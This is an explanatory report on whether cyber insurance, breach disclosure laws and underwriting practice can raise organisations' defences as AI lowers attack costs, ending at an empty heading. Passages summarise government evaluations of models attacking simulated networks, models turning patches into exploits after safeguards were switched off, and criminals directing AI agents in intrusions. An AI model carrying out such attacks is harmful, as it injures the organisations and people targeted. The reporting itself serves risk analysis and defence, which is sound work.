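# Cyber insurance, disclosure laws and AI-assisted attacks: can they raise defences fast enough?

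## Cyber insurance, disclosure laws and how their effects are measured

Cyber insurance pays some of an organisation's costs after a computer break-in or system failure. Disclosure laws require organisations to reveal such incidents to the people affected, a government body or investors. Policymakers have hoped that both would also make organisations defend themselves better, because insurers can demand security controls before they sell cover and because a public breach is embarrassing and expensive. Whether they work well enough depends on how much safer they make organisations, how many organisations they affect and how soon, at a time when AI is making attacks cheaper.

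Cyber insurance and disclosure laws both respond to the same economic problem. An organisation pays for its own security, but other people bear much of the harm when that security fails, so it tends to spend less than would be best for everyone. *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (Moore, 2024) illustrates this with Equifax, a US credit bureau that lost control of the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017. Equifax bore only part of the harm. The rest fell on the people in the files, possibly on banks and healthcare organisations through extra fraud, and on the US government, because the files covered employees with security clearances. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Good security also benefits outsiders. Each firm that withstands ransomware makes attacks slightly less profitable for the gangs, which helps even firms that did nothing.

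A model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb illustrates the gap. In the model, each extra dollar of security buys a smaller cut in the chance of a breach, so a firm should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Under their assumptions, a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss. Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million a year to breaches and outsiders expect to lose another $2 million. The firm has no reason to spend more than $370,000, but counting outsiders' losses as well raises the ceiling to $1.11 million. Moore cautions that Gordon and Loeb chose their curves for mathematical convenience, so the example is a better guide to whether firms underspend than to how much they do.

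Most firms do not disclose attacks unless the law requires it, so other firms have little idea how likely an attack is or what it would cost them.

### How an intrusion unfolds

Many intrusions follow a similar course. The attacker gets in with a stolen password, a phishing email or a software flaw that the victim has not yet patched, then moves from machine to machine, gaining wider access rights. The damage comes last, when the attacker copies data, encrypts files and demands a ransom, or does both.

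Baseline controls, meaning ordinary protections, can interrupt each step of an attack. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is seldom enough. Prompt patching closes known flaws. Endpoint monitoring (software that watches laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour) can catch an intruder who is still moving through the network. Tested backups let the victim rebuild without paying a ransom, but they don't protect data the intruder has already stolen.

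The relative importance of these controls shifts as attackers change their habits. Verizon (2026), a telecoms company that also sells security services, traced 31% of the breaches in its annual report to exploited flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse accounted for 13% (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Verizon DBIR*), so the figures predate the AI models of 2026.

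Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with unauthorised access to the victim's virtual private network, which remote staff use to reach an office network, and 18% with unauthorised access to remote desktop software. These figures look different from Verizon's but are compatible with them, since Verizon categorises attacks by method and Coalition by the system attacked.

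### What a cyber policy covers

A cyber policy usually combines first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays for the organisation's own losses, such as lost business during an outage and the cost of recovering data. Third-party cover pays what the organisation owes to others, including the costs of lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion in 2025, around 1% of all property and casualty insurance. They wrote the report, which is also the source of the Coalition figures above, for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

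Underwriting is the process by which an insurer decides whom to cover, at what price and on what terms. Customers usually buy through a broker, whose commission tends to be a percentage of the price. Woods and Moore, in their 2019 article *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, which draws on interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, point out that brokers therefore earn more by negotiating broader cover with fewer security duties than by negotiating a cheaper policy with more of them.

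Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. Reinsurance matters a great deal in the cyber market because of accumulation risk, the danger that one event produces claims from many policyholders at once. A single fire rarely destroys houses in different cities, but a single software fault can disrupt thousands of firms that run the same program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at many firms, and Delta Air Lines alone lost over $500 million.

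A cyber insurance policy has a premium, which is its price; a retention, which is the part of a loss the policyholder pays first; and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. For example, a firm might pay a $20,000 premium for a policy with a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit. If a ransomware attack costs the firm $400,000, it pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $350,000. If the attack costs $1.5 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm pays the other $500,000.

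Now suppose the insurer has sold 1,000 such policies, receives 30 claims in a year and pays an average of $300,000 on each. Claims frequency is 3% and claims severity is $300,000. The loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums earned, is $9 million over $20 million, or 45%. When loss ratios rise, insurers tend to raise prices and tighten terms, which the trade calls a hard market. In a soft market, they compete for customers with low premiums and loose terms.

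Insurers have long worried about adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that riskier firms are more likely to buy cover that the insurer has not priced for their risk. Moral hazard means that insured firms take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Moore thinks moral hazard has mattered little so far in cybersecurity because no policy fully compensates the victim.

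Insurance makes a firm bear only part of the harm that its weak security causes others. Third-party cover shifts legal liability to the insurer, who then has a reason to demand controls or charge more, but the premium doesn't reflect harm that nobody can sue over. Woods and Moore also point out that an insurer covers only some of a client's possible losses, so a control is worth more to the client than to the insurer. A rational client would already have bought any control that pays for itself, so it is unclear why the insurer would offer a stronger incentive than the client already has. The best reply is that one client's security can protect another, so an insurer that covers both benefits and could offer discounts in return. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this idea, which suggests that in 2019 it was more theory than practice.

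### Two kinds of disclosure

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell the people whose data was exposed, and sometimes a regulator. California's original 2003 statute, since amended, applied to anyone doing business in the state who held computerised personal data. They had to notify residents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" if an unauthorised person had acquired the residents' unencrypted data, or if the business reasonably believed so. Every other state had a breach notification law by 2018.

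Kesari explains in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that the state laws all specify which data count, which organisations must comply, what triggers the duty to notify, and how fast notice must go out. Most states also let a firm stay silent if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. The laws are meant to help people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit files, and to give firms a reason to avoid breaches, but a law can achieve one of these aims without the other.

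Incident reporting rules require organisations to inform a government body or investors. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), for example, will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These deadlines are not yet binding. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report.

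CISA wants the reports so that it can recognise a campaign early and warn its next likely targets. Unlike a letter to customers, a confidential report brings the victim little public shame, so any gain in security has to come from what CISA learns and how quickly it shares it.

The two levers also interact. Moore observes that cyber insurance became prominent only after notification laws came into force.

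### Measuring an effect

To measure the effect of a law or an insurance policy, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones does not solve this problem, because the two groups differed before anyone bought a policy.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose work appears in the report by Pain and Romanosky, studied contracts that a large insurance broker sold between 2019 and 2022, along with data on US cyber incidents. Firms with past incidents or worse scores from outside security raters were more likely to buy cover, so a raw comparison would show insured firms suffering more attacks even if the insurance had helped them. Insurers also reject weak applicants, which has the opposite effect of making insurance look more protective than it is. Allianz, for example, refused a financial firm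 with inadequate endpoint and network protection. Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying cover, which is some evidence against moral hazard but does not show that cover made them safer.

Data on security spending can mislead in the same way. Firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks, because valuable targets spend more and because firms increase spending after an attack. In one study Moore cites, which accounted for the timing of the investment and the firm's industry, firms with more controls had fewer incidents.

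Laws offer a better chance, since states passed them at different times. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group subject to a new law with the change in a group that is not. Kesari gives an example with four numbers, the identity theft reports per 100,000 residents in Colorado, which adopted a notification law, and in New Mexico, which had none:

| | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
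| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89.0 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Estimated effect | | | −8.0 |

Colorado's reports fell by 3.5 per 100,000 people while New Mexico's rose by 4.5. If Colorado's would otherwise have risen as much as New Mexico's, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000. Looking at Colorado alone would understate the effect as 3.5, and comparing only the two states' 2007 figures would make the law look harmful, because Colorado still had more reports.

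That "if" is what economists call the parallel trends assumption. It means that without the law, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both states, though they could have started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the states moved similarly before the law, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. With only two states and two years, the −8 also includes the effect of anything else peculiar to New Mexico in 2007, so it is a teaching example and not an estimate of what such laws achieve.

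When no single state makes a good comparison, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares a state that passed a law with a weighted average of states without one. The weights are chosen so that the average closely tracks the state in the years before its law. The estimated effect in any later year is Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + …), where Y is the state's actual figure, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the figures for the comparison states, and the w's are their weights. The reliability of the estimate depends on how close the match was before the law. Kesari had only about twenty years of data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which left few years before the laws to match on.

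Different adoption dates make a law's effect harder to measure, because a state that already has a law is a poor comparison for a state just getting one. Suppose a law cuts reports by 5 in its first year and by 10 from its second year on, and nothing else changes. State A adopts it in year one and State B in year two. Between those years, reports fall by 5 in both states, in A because the law takes fuller effect and in B because it begins. Difference-in-differences with A as the comparison therefore gives an effect of zero, even though the law works in both states. The standard regression for such data, two-way fixed effects, can include comparisons of this kind in its average. Kesari used a version of synthetic control built for staggered dates, which draws its comparisons from states without the law. No such states remained once the last ones had adopted, so Kesari had to leave late adopters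 such as Alabama and South Dakota out of the analysis of first laws.

One state's law can also affect people in other states. A national company that starts encrypting its data because of one state's law will probably do so everywhere, which protects people in the comparison states too. The measured difference between states then understates the law's effect.

### Why breach counts mislead

Breach counts can mislead about whether disclosure laws reduce breaches, because researchers can count only the breaches that become public, and the laws make more of them public. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year, of which 20 become public. After it passes a disclosure law, breaches fall to 80, but 60 of them become public. The true number has fallen by a fifth while the official count has tripled. A difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in that state with the change in states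 without a new law, does not remove this bias, because the share of breaches made public jumps only in the state that passed the law, and just when the law takes effect.

The share of incidents that go unreported may be large. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by the security vendor Viking Cloud in which 71% of cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland said they might not report a breach. Public tallies of incidents have risen over the past two decades as disclosure duties have spread, and nobody can say exactly how much of the rise comes from increased disclosure. The newest figures are too low because reports of recent incidents are still coming in.

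Researchers can measure harm instead. Kesari used identity theft complaints collected by the FTC, which depend on victims' willingness to complain rather than firms' willingness to report breaches. A letter announcing a breach might prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but Kesari finds little evidence of this. A bigger drawback for judging defences is that identity theft can fall because people froze their credit files after a warning, even if firms are no harder to break into.

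Insurance claims record actual losses, but only for firms that bought cover and chose to claim, and some prefer to hide an attack even from their insurer. Losses below the retention are also mostly missing from claims data, so an insurer that doubles its retentions will probably receive fewer claims the following year, even if attacks are just as frequent.

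## How AI changes the cost and speed of intrusion

Most people who break into company networks do it for money, and they attack when they expect to profit. This means p × V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of the attempt. If an attack on a small firm would yield $50,000 and has a 2% chance of success, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A rational criminal won't make it if it takes $3,000 of skilled labour. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the criminal will attack, even though the firm's defences haven't changed.

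An attack breaks even when its success rate equals C/V, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success. If a success is worth $50,000, that rate is 6% when an attempt costs $3,000 and 0.6% when it costs $300. Suppose an insurer persuades the firm to adopt a control that halves the attacker's chances, from 2% to 1%. An attempt is then worth $500 on average, so at a cost of $300 the attacker still makes it. The control halves the firm's expected loss from each attempt, but deterring the attacker would take a success rate below 0.6%, a cut of more than 70%. The firm could also reduce the value of a success. If tested backups meant that an intruder could expect only $14,000, a 2% chance would be worth $280 and the attack would not pay.

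The example assumes that AI cuts every part of the cost by the same proportion, which may be wrong. Suppose $2,000 of the original $3,000 pays for the break-in and $1,000 for negotiating with the victim and moving the money. If AI cuts the first part by 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the attempt costs $1,200, which is still more than the attempt is worth. A single step that still needs a person can therefore keep small firms unprofitable to attack.

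### Why weak defences used to be enough

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching, have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth a human's time. Vulnerable companies far outnumber trained attackers. A skilled person has had to pick the target, find a way in and work through an unfamiliar network, and people with those skills can often earn a good living legally. Police also catch some attackers, partly by recognising their habits and the tools they reuse.

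Murphy and Stone expect AI to loosen all of these limits. An attacker can hand much of the work to a model, a novice can attempt things that used to need training, and investigators have fewer human habits to recognise. AI attack uplift is the speed, scale or skill that an attacker gains from using AI.

They worry about speed as much as cost, and use Equifax as an example. On 6 March 2017 the makers of a program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

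Murphy and Stone dispute the view that cheaper attacks would change little because criminals already hold back from most firms for fear of provoking governments. They argue that restraint gets harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which set off panic buying of petrol in the American South, said it had not meant to cause such disruption.

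A tougher objection is that a weak firm may be right to do nothing if a breach would cost it less than prevention. Murphy and Stone answer that firms that wait will all try to hire at once from an already short supply of workers, that rebuilding old systems takes months or years, and that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Only the first two answers give the firm itself a reason to start early.

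The argument is more convincing about the direction of the change than about its size. It includes no estimate of how many firms lie between the old and new break-even points, and it assumes that criminals will obtain capable models that do as they ask.

### What AI does for defenders

AI also helps defenders, and whether it helps them more than attackers depends on how much each side invests. Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment by both sides tends to favour the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. To see why, suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw they have found that the defender has not fixed.

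| Share the attacker finds | Share the defender fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

As attackers and defenders improve together, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls, because the defender eventually finds nearly every flaw. The last row shows a trailing-edge organisation, whose attackers improve while its defences do not. Real software keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws, so no defender finishes the search.

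In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would affect each. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The arguments for defenders include that they design the networks attackers must cross, can watch what happens on them, can recover from damage, and outnumber the attackers.

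AI could strengthen several of these defences. Murphy and Stone expect it to catch flaws before software goes on sale, to keep the kind of inventory that would have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, and eventually to give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. They are less sure how soon weak organisations will benefit. Most of the code these organisations will use has already been written, and every company's network is different, so fitting monitoring tools to it takes money and staff. Writing fixes faster has limited benefit, because much of the delay comes after a fix is released, when customers don't install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, says that vendors fix 96.9% of the flaws it reports within its deadline of about 90 days.

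AI already helps software makers a great deal. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, more than all the flaws people reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Such fixes also reach badly run organisations if they let their software update automatically.

Finding flaws in one's own network is harder. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tried it on its own systems, a model found a serious weakness for under £150 in computing charges, but the institute's most experienced engineers then had to separate the important reports from the rest. Organisations that lag behind in security rarely have such people.

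### What models can do on their own

AISI also tests how well models attack without human help. It gives them self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Two models that appeared in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

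The estimate is rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task it could handle. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text), which understates what the models can do. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out of the calculation. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

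AISI tests models on longer attacks using simulated company networks. Attacking one of them takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In these tests the attacker starts inside the network, and nobody is defending it. AISI's summary, quoted in The Record, was that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access. Many trailing-edge organisations fit that description, though Mythos is not much of a threat to a bank with security analysts working overnight. AISI plans to add active defences, but until it does, its figures are of little use for estimating how far ordinary controls would lower p, the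 attacker's chance of success.

AISI's figures on C, the cost, are more useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one long run against a simulated network at about $85 with either of two Claude models. The same run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek respectively. An expert working for 20 hours at, say, $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

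These prices are per attempt, successful or not. GLM-5.2 got as far through the network as the older Claude model and then stalled, and V4-Pro did worse. But cheap attempts can be profitable even if nearly all of them fail. If computing were the only cost, a $46 attempt at a $50,000 prize would be worth making with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

### Time to exploit

The time to exploit is the time between a flaw becoming public and its first use in attacks. It matters because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models could turn such fixes into working code that exploits the flaw. The researchers all work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing how capable its models are.

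Researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for part of Firefox, and it produced eight working exploits without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. It produced the first within an hour, 18 days before the Firefox release that contained the fix. A second test used flaws in Windows, and SecurityWeek counted 16 exploits across the two tests. Anthropic's publicly available models also produced some exploits once the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. Each exploit cost less than $2,000 in tokens, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*.

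Other people could soon do much the same with a model that anyone can download. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. An attacker pays this once and can use the exploit on every organisation that runs the program, so across 1,000 targets it adds about a dollar to the cost of each attack.

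Prompt patching can't protect anyone during those 18 days, because there is no patch to install. Even an insurer that required patching within a day of release would not close that gap. Until the patch is released, organisations depend on their other baseline controls, such as monitoring and backups.

These are laboratory times, and an exploit is only part of an attack. Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re point out in Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss* that attackers must still match the exploit to a target and run it on a real network, where exploits often fail. They also argue that criminals have rarely lacked ways in and have found it harder to decide which ones are worth using, and that extra sophistication adds little for those after quick money. This is a good reason to expect a smaller effect on losses than the laboratory results suggest, but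 it doesn't refute Murphy and Stone's argument, because a cheaper attack changes which targets are worth attacking.

### What attackers have done with AI

The best public accounts of real attacks with AI come from Anthropic, which investigates people who misuse its models. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that orchestration (how well users organise AI to run an operation), rather than technical skill, now separates the dangerous users from the rest.

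Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, the AI carried out the attack itself or directed other AI agents, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they went from one stolen credential to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Security alerts reviewed the next morning would come too late to stop either attack.

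*AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) describes another case, in which a single French-speaking activist breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist worked for a month entirely on AI access keys stolen from other organisations. An attacker with stolen keys pays nothing for computing, so even the low prices AISI calculated can overstate the cost.

Anthropic says that it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical. It can report only the misuse that it detects on its own service, and it benefits from showing that its detection works. The cases therefore show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are or how many would have succeeded without AI. In all of the cyber operations, the criminals used weaker models than Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's two most capable.

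### What restricting access buys

AI companies can limit their strongest models to selected customers, refuse dangerous requests and ban abusers. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run in private. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long restricting access can delay attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of six or seven months means open-weight models can handle tasks about 40% as long as the best closed models can.

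If open-weight models catch up at the rate Epoch AI estimates, they would match the April 2026 models in October or November of that year. AISI cautions that they may take longer, because the April models were a larger advance than those before them. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models, which fits a lag of several months.

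The delay helps only if defenders use it. Cyber policies usually run for a year, so a policy sold on the day a restricted model appears will probably still be in force when criminals can download an equally capable one. Criminals can also use other AI models in the meantime. Anthropic's cases all involved closed models, but attackers already use open ones too. Researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

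### What insurance claims show so far

*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that the insurer Coalition's overall claims frequency stayed roughly stable from 2022 through 2025, although insurers might expect more claims if attacks have become so much cheaper. The exception was business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a company's mailbox and typically uses it for fraud. Those claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Daniel Woods, who also co-wrote the 2019 study of Lloyd's underwriters, now works for Coalition.

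Woods thinks AI is having its greatest immediate effect where criminals can automate what they already do, as in email compromise. Writing the lures, stealing the passwords and searching a mailbox for something valuable used to take patient work. AI can increasingly do all of this, so many attempts that were once not worth the effort now are. The frauds are also getting more elaborate. In one claim that Coalition handled in 2026, an employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive.

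Email fraud can also be profitable at a very low success rate, because each attempt costs little. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in August 2026 Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails, with signs of AI assistance, that posed as messages from executives and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. One payment per million emails would bring in almost $50,000.

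Woods gives EvilTokens as an example of the new automation. This criminal service used AI at every stage of an attack, and Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). It stole login tokens, the digital passes a system issues after a user signs in, so a thief with one may get past multi-factor authentication. EvilTokens appeared only in February 2026, so it may have helped to keep claims rising but can't have started the rise in late 2025. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributes to the increase, but the claims figures alone aren't enough to show this. Email compromise could also have risen for other reasons, such as criminals turning away from ransomware as more victims restore from backups.

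The stable overall figure is even harder to interpret, because the number of claims is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. An insurer would receive 30 claims a year if its policyholders faced 10,000 attempts and 0.3% succeeded, or if they faced 20,000 and 0.15% succeeded. Coalition's claim frequency would have stayed flat if AI had made little difference, but also if attacks had doubled while its customers' defences became twice as good. Coalition also chooses its customers, so its figures probably leave out the worst-defended organisations. Other insurers' customers may have fared differently. Rosanes cites data from the broker Lockton in which incidents became more frequent in 2025.

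The stable period also ended before the models of April 2026 existed. Brown and Carr warn that claims data always describe past losses, so an insurer that waits for them to confirm a change will act late. Ariel Re has an interest in the warning, but the reasoning holds for any insurer. Brown and Carr expect incidents to become more frequent, and to come closer together because attackers can exploit a widely used program faster. An insurer could then have a normal number of claims for years and still face a growing risk of a month with very heavy losses.

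## How underwriting turns a firm's security into price and terms

An insurer can reward good security only if it can find out how secure a firm is, and most policies leave little money for that. The firm in the earlier example pays $20,000 a year for a $1 million limit with a $50,000 retention. That premium has to cover claims, the broker's commission and the insurer's costs, so the insurer won't send an engineer to inspect the firm's network. Instead, the firm describes its own security on a form, and the insurer mostly relies on the answers.

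For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters about their methods. Eight used such forms, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits, and only one inspected clients on site.

How much an underwriter checks depends on the client's size. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, ran a focus group of 12 insurance professionals with funding from the insurer AXIS. The participants said that a large client might present its security to the underwriter in person, while a small one often supplied only the form. A claims specialist in the group warned that "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you", but small firms have many insurers to choose from and may go elsewhere if the questions are a nuisance.

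### The application form

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice*, collected 68 application forms from Britain, the United States and Australia, dating from 2016 to 2023. They compared their questions with three standards: Cyber Essentials, the British government's short list of basic protections; ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; and the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The average form had 26 security questions, though a few had fewer than five and one had 168.

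| Subject | Forms with at least one question on it |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | 84% |
| Malware protection | 79% |
| Software updates | 74% |
| Secure settings | 69% |
| Control of user access | 60% |
| Managing an incident | 40% |
| Recovering from an incident | 4% |

The first five subjects make up Cyber Essentials. A form counted as covering a subject if it had at least one question on it, yet 40% of the forms had none on user access, which includes multi-factor authentication. The bottom figure understates how often insurers ask about recovery, because Adriko and Nurse counted questions about backups, which many insurers ask, under protection rather than recovery. They also suggest that insurers may not ask about recovery because they supply response teams themselves.

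More than half of these forms are from before 2020, so they are a dated guide to current practice, and insurers may ask more questions in later phone calls. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, lists multi-factor authentication, endpoint monitoring and robust backups among the minimum standards insurers now use.

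A bigger weakness is that insurers mostly ask whether a control exists and rarely whether it works. One specialist in the focus group gave the example of a firm with an automated security training programme whose staff fail more phishing tests each time. The firm can still truthfully say that it trains its staff. The group wanted better evidence of whether controls work, but one participant doubted that they would get it, because the security managers who deal with insurers would be reporting on their own performance and some would look bad.

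The wording of the questions also matters. Adriko and Nurse found an insurer asking whether applicants "regularly" applied patches, without defining the word. Another asked about monthly patching, so a firm that patched every fortnight might answer no and look worse than one that patched once a month. A third asked whether applicants installed critical patches within 30 days. That may have been a reasonable test when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, but attackers can now use AI to turn a patch into an exploit within hours, and a firm that takes four weeks to install it can still answer yes.

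Application forms do seem to make firms spend money on security. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by Sophos, a security company, in which 76% of companies said they had invested more in their defences to apply for insurance. In another survey, by the security company Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies sell security products, and neither figure shows how many firms would have spent the money anyway. The surveys are better evidence that firms notice what insurers want than that the purchases made them safer.

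### The outside scan

Many insurers check the form against a scan, in which software examines the parts of a firm's network that anyone can reach over the internet. It looks for open connections, software with known flaws and signs of malware. Specialist companies turn the findings into a security score, similar to a credit score. The scan doesn't need the firm's cooperation, and it can find an unpatched server even if the firm wrote on the form that its servers were patched.

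An external scan can reveal an exposed remote desktop system, where many ransomware attacks start, but it won't show whether the firm has tested its backups or what an intruder could reach once inside. An internal scan would show more, but it needs the client's permission and someone to run it. The form and the scan therefore complement each other, and an insurer that used both well would be much harder to mislead.

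According to Currat and colleagues, who interviewed insurers and brokers, underwriting has moved from fixed questionnaires towards scans, outside scores and continuous assessment. Dingchen Ning's study, cited earlier on who buys cover, provides a way to check how far this shift had gone by 2022.

### What decided cover and price

Ning had contracts from a large US broker and surveys in which the broker's clients assessed their own security. The surveys, which were most complete for 2021 and 2022, distinguished firms that meant to apply for insurance from firms that obtained it, so Ning could study the insurers' choices separately from the customers'.

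A firm's self-assessment predicted whether it got cover, but its outside score and size were not statistically significant predictors. The outside score did not meaningfully affect premiums either. Insurers seem to have controlled their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover, particularly for large firms, while small firms with recent incidents received higher limits.

This gave firms a poor incentive to improve their security. Better answers on the questionnaire could help a firm get cover, but a better result on the harder-to-fake measure did not noticeably lower its price.

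There are innocent explanations. The scores may have been available only to large insurers. Scoring companies also revise scores after incidents, so a score can look like a better predictor in hindsight than it was at the time of underwriting. The data come from one broker and end in 2022, and a result that falls short of statistical significance doesn't rule out a small effect. Insurers may well use scans more now, but Ning's results are a reason not to treat the use of scans as proof that scans affect the price.

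Ning found that firms did not become riskier after buying insurance. However, if a firm stopped testing its backups, its outside score would not change, so Ning would notice only if the firm also suffered more incidents.

A cap on cover gives the client some reason to take care, because it leaves the client to pay for the worst losses. But the insurer may set the cap for reasons unrelated to the client's controls. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, argue that cyber cover is scarce because losses can be enormous, their likelihood is uncertain and insurers know less than their clients do. They found that insurers rely mainly on capital from within their own corporate groups to supply it. A firm can't raise its cap by patching faster if the cap reflects how much its insurer can afford to lose.

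Other evidence also suggests that security has been a modest part of the price. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes a study of US policy filings in which many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, and only the more sophisticated ones took answers about security into account. One participant in the focus group thought that a client's sector, turnover, and numbers of employees and customers determined 80% of the pricing decision. Insurers then adjust the calculated price for competition, the cost of reinsurance and their own appetite for risk.

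### A discount or a refusal

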